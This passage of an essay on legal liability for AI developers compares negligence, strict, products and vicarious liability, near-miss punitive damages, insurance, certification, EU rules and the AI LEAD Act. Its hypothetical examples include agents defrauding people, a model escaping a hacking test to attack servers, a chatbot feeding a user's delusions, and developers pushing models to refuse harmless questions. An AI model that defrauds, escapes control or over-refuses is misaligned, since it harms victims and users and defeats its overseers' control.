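Other scholars would treat a model like an employee. Under vicarious liability, a company pays if its driver carelessly hits someone while making deliveries, even if it hired and trained her well. This approach could help the retired teacher in the earlier example, who lost $30,000 to an agent posing as a bank, because an employer can be liable for an employee's fraud.

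*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) instead proposes reducing developers' liability by protecting those that meet certified safety standards from suits over their users' misuse.

### Whether victims can prove carelessness

Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, writing mainly about self-driving cars, warn that negligence trials would turn into long, expensive arguments about obscure engineering failures. Weil adds that a plaintiff who proves the developer skipped a test must also prove that the test would have prevented her injury. This is a serious obstacle in the suits over GPT-4o. Under strict liability, she would only have to prove that the model caused the injury.

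Ramakrishnan argues that courts can judge what managers knew and decided without understanding every calculation inside a model. A court can decide that a hospital trained a nurse badly without knowing how her brain works. If a model clearly misbehaves, his proposed malfunction doctrine would let the victim take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness.

Courts have also relaxed the rules on causation. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital told a woman to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Nobody could show for certain that the overdose, rather than the drug itself, caused the disease. A federal appeals court held that a judge or jury may infer that carelessness caused an accident if the conduct was careless because it made that kind of accident more likely, though not every court goes this far.

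Strict liability would not resolve some of the hardest questions about causation. A victim of misuse would still have to show that the attacker would have failed without the model.

California's products liability law offers a useful compromise. Under one of the state's tests, if the plaintiff proves that a product's design was a substantial factor in her injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Shifting the burden of proof this way suits AI cases because the developer has most of the evidence.

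Negligence suits benefit the public by giving plaintiffs' lawyers a reason to find out what a company knew. Lawyers who could win without that evidence might not look for it. Ramakrishnan takes this point seriously, but thinks it may be unfair to make a victim with a good case spend more money so that everyone else can learn from it.

### Whether a careful developer takes too many risks

Suppose a truck driver takes a long scenic route to the grocery store and drives perfectly. Each extra mile puts pedestrians at slightly more risk, but hardly any court would call the detour negligent. If she had to pay for every accident she caused, she would take the long route only when the view was worth the added risk. Economists therefore argue that strict liability affects how much of a risky activity people do, as well as how carefully they do it.

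Weil applies this argument to AI. If no known precaution would have stopped a model from causing harm, the victim can't name one the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), Lord Reid said that if cricket creates a substantial risk at a particular ground, "it should not be played there at all".

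But Bessie Stone, who was hit by a cricket ball in the street outside the ground, lost her case. The House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent because the chance of this happening was so small. She received no compensation for her injury, although it came from a risk that the club had reasonably taken for its own benefit.

Ramakrishnan's reply works for a model that is plainly too dangerous to release, but it doesn't fully answer Weil's point about smaller risks. Suppose a developer runs 500 careful hacking tests when it would have learned as much from 300. If a model escapes during the 400th test, the victim will struggle to prove that this test was unnecessary. Strict liability would give the developer a reason to consider whether it needed the last 200 tests.

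### Benefits the developer can't capture

Suppose people ask a chatbot how much of a common painkiller is safe. The answer helps thousands of parents, but one person uses it to take an overdose. The developer earns almost nothing from each useful answer. If it had to pay for every overdose, it might train the model to refuse everyone. Under negligence, the developer pays only if giving the answer was unreasonable.

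Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it can drive a product off the market even when the product's benefits to the public outweigh the damage it does. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English judge said that if a dangerous machine doesn't earn enough to pay for the damage it does, the public is better off without it. That reasoning works only if the owner's earnings reflect most of the machine's benefits. Vaccines are worth far more to the public than their makers earn from them, and Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market.

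Weil and the economist Steven Shavell would have the government subsidize activities that benefit the public, while still making companies pay for the harm they cause. But a general grant wouldn't stop a developer from saving money by refusing questions about painkillers. The government would have to reward particular kinds of useful answers, which would be very difficult to administer.

The objection is persuasive for released models, because much of their value comes from what they let users do. It is weaker against a narrow rule, and Ramakrishnan himself is open to strict products liability for behavior such as encouraging a psychotic user's delusions, since such behavior strongly suggests that the developer was careless anyway.

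### Internal deployment and stolen weights

Products liability covers only products that a company sells or distributes. OpenAI staff carried the weights of the o3 model to the Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases with an armed escort, according to a report that Ramakrishnan quotes. If a company sent weights to a government safety tester without such precautions and a thief stole and misused them, the victims probably couldn't rely on products liability.

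Products liability can also fail people who never used the product. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued a company over fertilizer allegedly used in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected their claims in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), partly because they couldn't show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. If an escaped model wrecks a hospital's servers, the hospital could face the same problem, because it was never a customer with expectations about the model.

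Vicarious liability has different gaps. An employer is usually liable only for what employees do as part of their work, so vicarious liability might not cover an AI agent that is sent to buy party supplies and defrauds a stranger along the way. It also wouldn't normally cover a stolen model, because the model would be working for the thief.

A court would also have to decide whether the model behaved carelessly. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is safe. A court might call the chatbot careless if it invented the answer, but if it copied the answer from a bad database that the developer supplied, it may have behaved reasonably even though the developer didn't. The developer's liability shouldn't depend on which of these happened. A 2025 Rhode Island bill, S0358, would still have judged the model's conduct but made it easier for victims to win. According to AI Frontiers'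 *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), the bill would have made developers liable to non-users for conduct that would be negligent or intentional if a person did it, and would have presumed that the model had whatever state of mind the claim required.

Negligence covers all of these situations, at least when someone suffers physical injury or property damage. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), a case about a man killed in the 2001 anthrax attacks, Florida's Supreme Court held that a laboratory handling material like anthrax owes the public a duty to guard against its theft. AI developers should owe a similar duty to guard the weights of dangerous models.

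| Source of the harm | Negligence | Strict liability for dangerous activities | Products liability | Vicarious liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot on the market | Yes | Unlikely | If a court treats it as a product | Perhaps |
| An agent that escapes an internal test | Yes | Possibly | No | If it acted as part of its task |
| Weights stolen before release | Yes | Possibly | No | No |
| Weights posted online for free | Yes | Unlikely | Perhaps, if the motive was commercial | No |

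Strict liability makes the most sense for dangerous internal tests. Courts generally won't apply the strict liability rule for explosives to companies that sell dangerous things, but a developer testing its own model is using the dangerous thing itself. The developer also decides how many tests to run, and strict liability for these tests wouldn't push it to refuse useful requests from the public. The tests benefit other people by revealing dangers, so a legislature should limit strict liability to the riskiest ones. Even then, the American rule usually covers only physical harm, so Hugging Face might recover nothing.

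### Harm larger than the developer's assets

A company can't pay more than it has. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer worth $5 billion whose model could cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three safety programs, and the last two columns of the table show what each would cost it under strict liability.

| Safety program | Price | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to the public | Developer's expected liability | Developer's total cost |
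|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive program is best for the public. It costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm. But a developer that cares only about money will choose the basic program, because it can't lose more than $5 billion no matter how much harm it causes.

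Negligence can do slightly better. If a jury would accept the advanced program as reasonable care, the developer can spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is cheaper than the basic program's total of $60 million. But a jury applying the Hand formula would require the comprehensive program. The developer would then be negligent with either cheaper program, and would go back to choosing the basic one.

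Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would also encourage the developer to buy the comprehensive program, but on his own figures it wouldn't. Even with no safety program, the developer expects to lose only $100 million, so the threat of damages gives it no reason to spend $200 million.

After one disaster, liability can even make a second more likely. A developer that expects the damages to bankrupt it has little more to lose, so it might rush out a risky new model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

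### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would make developers pay for catastrophic risks while they still can. When a model causes modest harm but could have caused a catastrophe, he would let courts add punitive damages for the larger risk, without proof of malice.

The earlier invented example shows how this might work. Each hacking test had a 2% chance of causing a $50 million intrusion and a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected harm from a catastrophe is therefore $10 million a test. To recover that amount from the intrusions alone, a court would divide it by their probability:

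$10 million ÷ 2% = $500 million

In 10,000 tests there would be about 200 intrusions. Punitive damages of $500 million for each would total $100 billion, the cost of the one expected catastrophe. (This ignores whatever part of the $100 billion the developer could pay itself.)

The idea is attractive because it gives a developer a strong reason to prevent small accidents that have the same causes as large ones. But the amount depends on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody can measure well. An expert who put it at 1 in 1,000 would recommend $5 billion for the same intrusion, while one who put it at 1 in a million would recommend $5 million.

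Weil's proposal also faces legal obstacles. The $500 million is ten times the compensation, a ratio that would be hard to defend under *State Farm*. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court held that juries can't use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. Weil would go further and charge developers for harm that hasn't happened to anyone. California would also have to change its statute on punitive damages.

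A legislature might do better to create a fine that a specialist agency would calculate and the state would collect. But any large charge for near misses would give developers another reason to hide them, so the law would also have to require developers to report them.

### Compulsory insurance

Requiring developers to buy insurance could also make them take large risks more seriously. Suppose the $5 billion developer had to insure against the full $200 billion of harm, and the insurer charged exactly the expected loss. Moving from the advanced program to the comprehensive one would cut the premium from $1 billion to $200 million, so the developer would spend the extra $150 million on the comprehensive program.

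Finding an insurer is difficult because a $200 billion claim would be larger than insurers have ever paid for a single disaster. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that insurers usually cap what they will pay and may be unable to price an unprecedented catastrophe. Some scholars also doubt that insurers supervise their customers as closely as the theory assumes.

The nuclear industry has a partial solution. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments, American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and share the cost of a large accident at any operator's plant, and the law caps their total liability. A similar arrangement for AI would give developers a reason to worry about one another's safety practices. If the damages from a catastrophe exceeded the cap, victims would still depend on the government for help.

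Weil favors both compulsory insurance and punitive damages, but California doesn't let insurers cover punitive damages. The state would have to change that rule before insurance could guarantee the payments he proposes. A more modest insurance requirement would still be worthwhile, because it would ensure that a small developer could pay the victims of an ordinary accident.

### Protection for certified developers

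Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the organization behind SB 813, when he published his proposal. Under it, the government would authorize several private bodies to check whether developers met a high standard of care. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from tort suits over harm caused by users' misuse.

Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. If a criminal uses a phone to defraud thousands of people, the victims can't sue the phone company. He also imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives the drinker human intelligence. He argues that it would make no sense to hold whoever sells the water liable for everything the drinkers do for the rest of time.

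He also has practical objections to lawsuits. Victims receive about half the money that tort suits produce, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal program for people injured by vaccines. Lawyers also tend to sue the richest company involved, even if a smaller company that built an unsafe product on its model is more to blame.

The comparison with telephones works well for a model that only helps a criminal send emails faster, but less well for a chatbot that helps plan a murder, because a phone company doesn't help plan its customers' crimes. Negligence also doesn't make a developer pay for everything its users do, only for harm that a reasonable precaution would have prevented.

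The vaccine program also pays victims from a fund. If certified developers were protected without a similar fund, a victim could often sue only the criminal, who probably has no money. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that a protected developer has less reason to do more than the standard requires, which could stop safety practices from improving while people still know little about the risks. Ball hopes that competition between certifiers will improve their standards. Competition could also let developers choose the most lenient certifier, though his proposal includes safeguards against that.

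Ball would protect developers only from suits over misuse. He agrees that if a model escaped from a test and began defrauding people online, its developer could and probably should be liable.

### The European Union's rules

The European Commission's AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have kept carelessness as the test for liability but made it easier for victims to win. For example, if a victim proved that a developer had been careless, a court could in some cases have presumed that the carelessness caused the model's harmful output. The EU abandoned the proposal in 2025, so each country's own law still governs negligence claims.

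The EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The victim must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

If a victim presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. Courts must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

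Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and certain losses of property and data. The hospital and Hugging Face couldn't use it because they aren't individuals, and the retired teacher couldn't because she lost only money. The directive also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

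A company has a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. That defense may excuse the unpredictable failures that worry Weil, although member states can remove it in some circumstances. They had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's government approved a draft law in December 2025.

### The AI LEAD Act

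The closest American proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue under a federal law based on products liability. That would largely end the argument in American courts over whether a chatbot is a product.

Congress had not passed the bill by autumn 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first. If senators reintroduce it, they should say clearly whether it covers internal deployment and stolen weights, since products liability normally covers neither.

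### Why liability can't replace regulation

Ramakrishnan defends negligence but doesn't think it can govern AI by itself. Lawsuits come after the harm, can't recover more than a company has, and can discourage companies from investigating their own models, so he also wants independent checks before anyone is hurt.

Van der Merwe and colleagues describe two further problems. Some harms, such as interference in an election, may not injure anyone in a way that tort law recognizes. Liability also depends on each company's estimate of the danger, so the company most eager to release a risky model may be the one that most underestimates the risk. A regulation that applies to every developer can require precautions regardless of what each company believes.

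Regulators may do no better than courts. They may know much less than the companies they oversee, and their rules can quickly go out of date. Ball doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough. The industry may also gain too much influence over a regulator's decisions. Courts in 50 states are harder to influence than one agency, and they can examine what actually happened in each case. But AI Frontiers warns that judges and state officials may also lack the expertise to set clear standards, and that detailed rules could produce "accountability theatre", with companies generating paperwork instead of making their models safer.

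These are good reasons to keep negligence suits alongside regulation. Complying with a rule shouldn't automatically protect a developer from liability, because the rule may be weak or out of date. A regulator can learn more about the risks by requiring companies to share test results and report accidents. It can also insist on a working shutdown system before a dangerous test begins, even if it understands the model less well than the developer does. Without compulsory insurance, neither negligence nor strict liability would give the $5 billion developer a financial reason to buy the comprehensive safety program, but a regulator could forbid it to proceed without that program.
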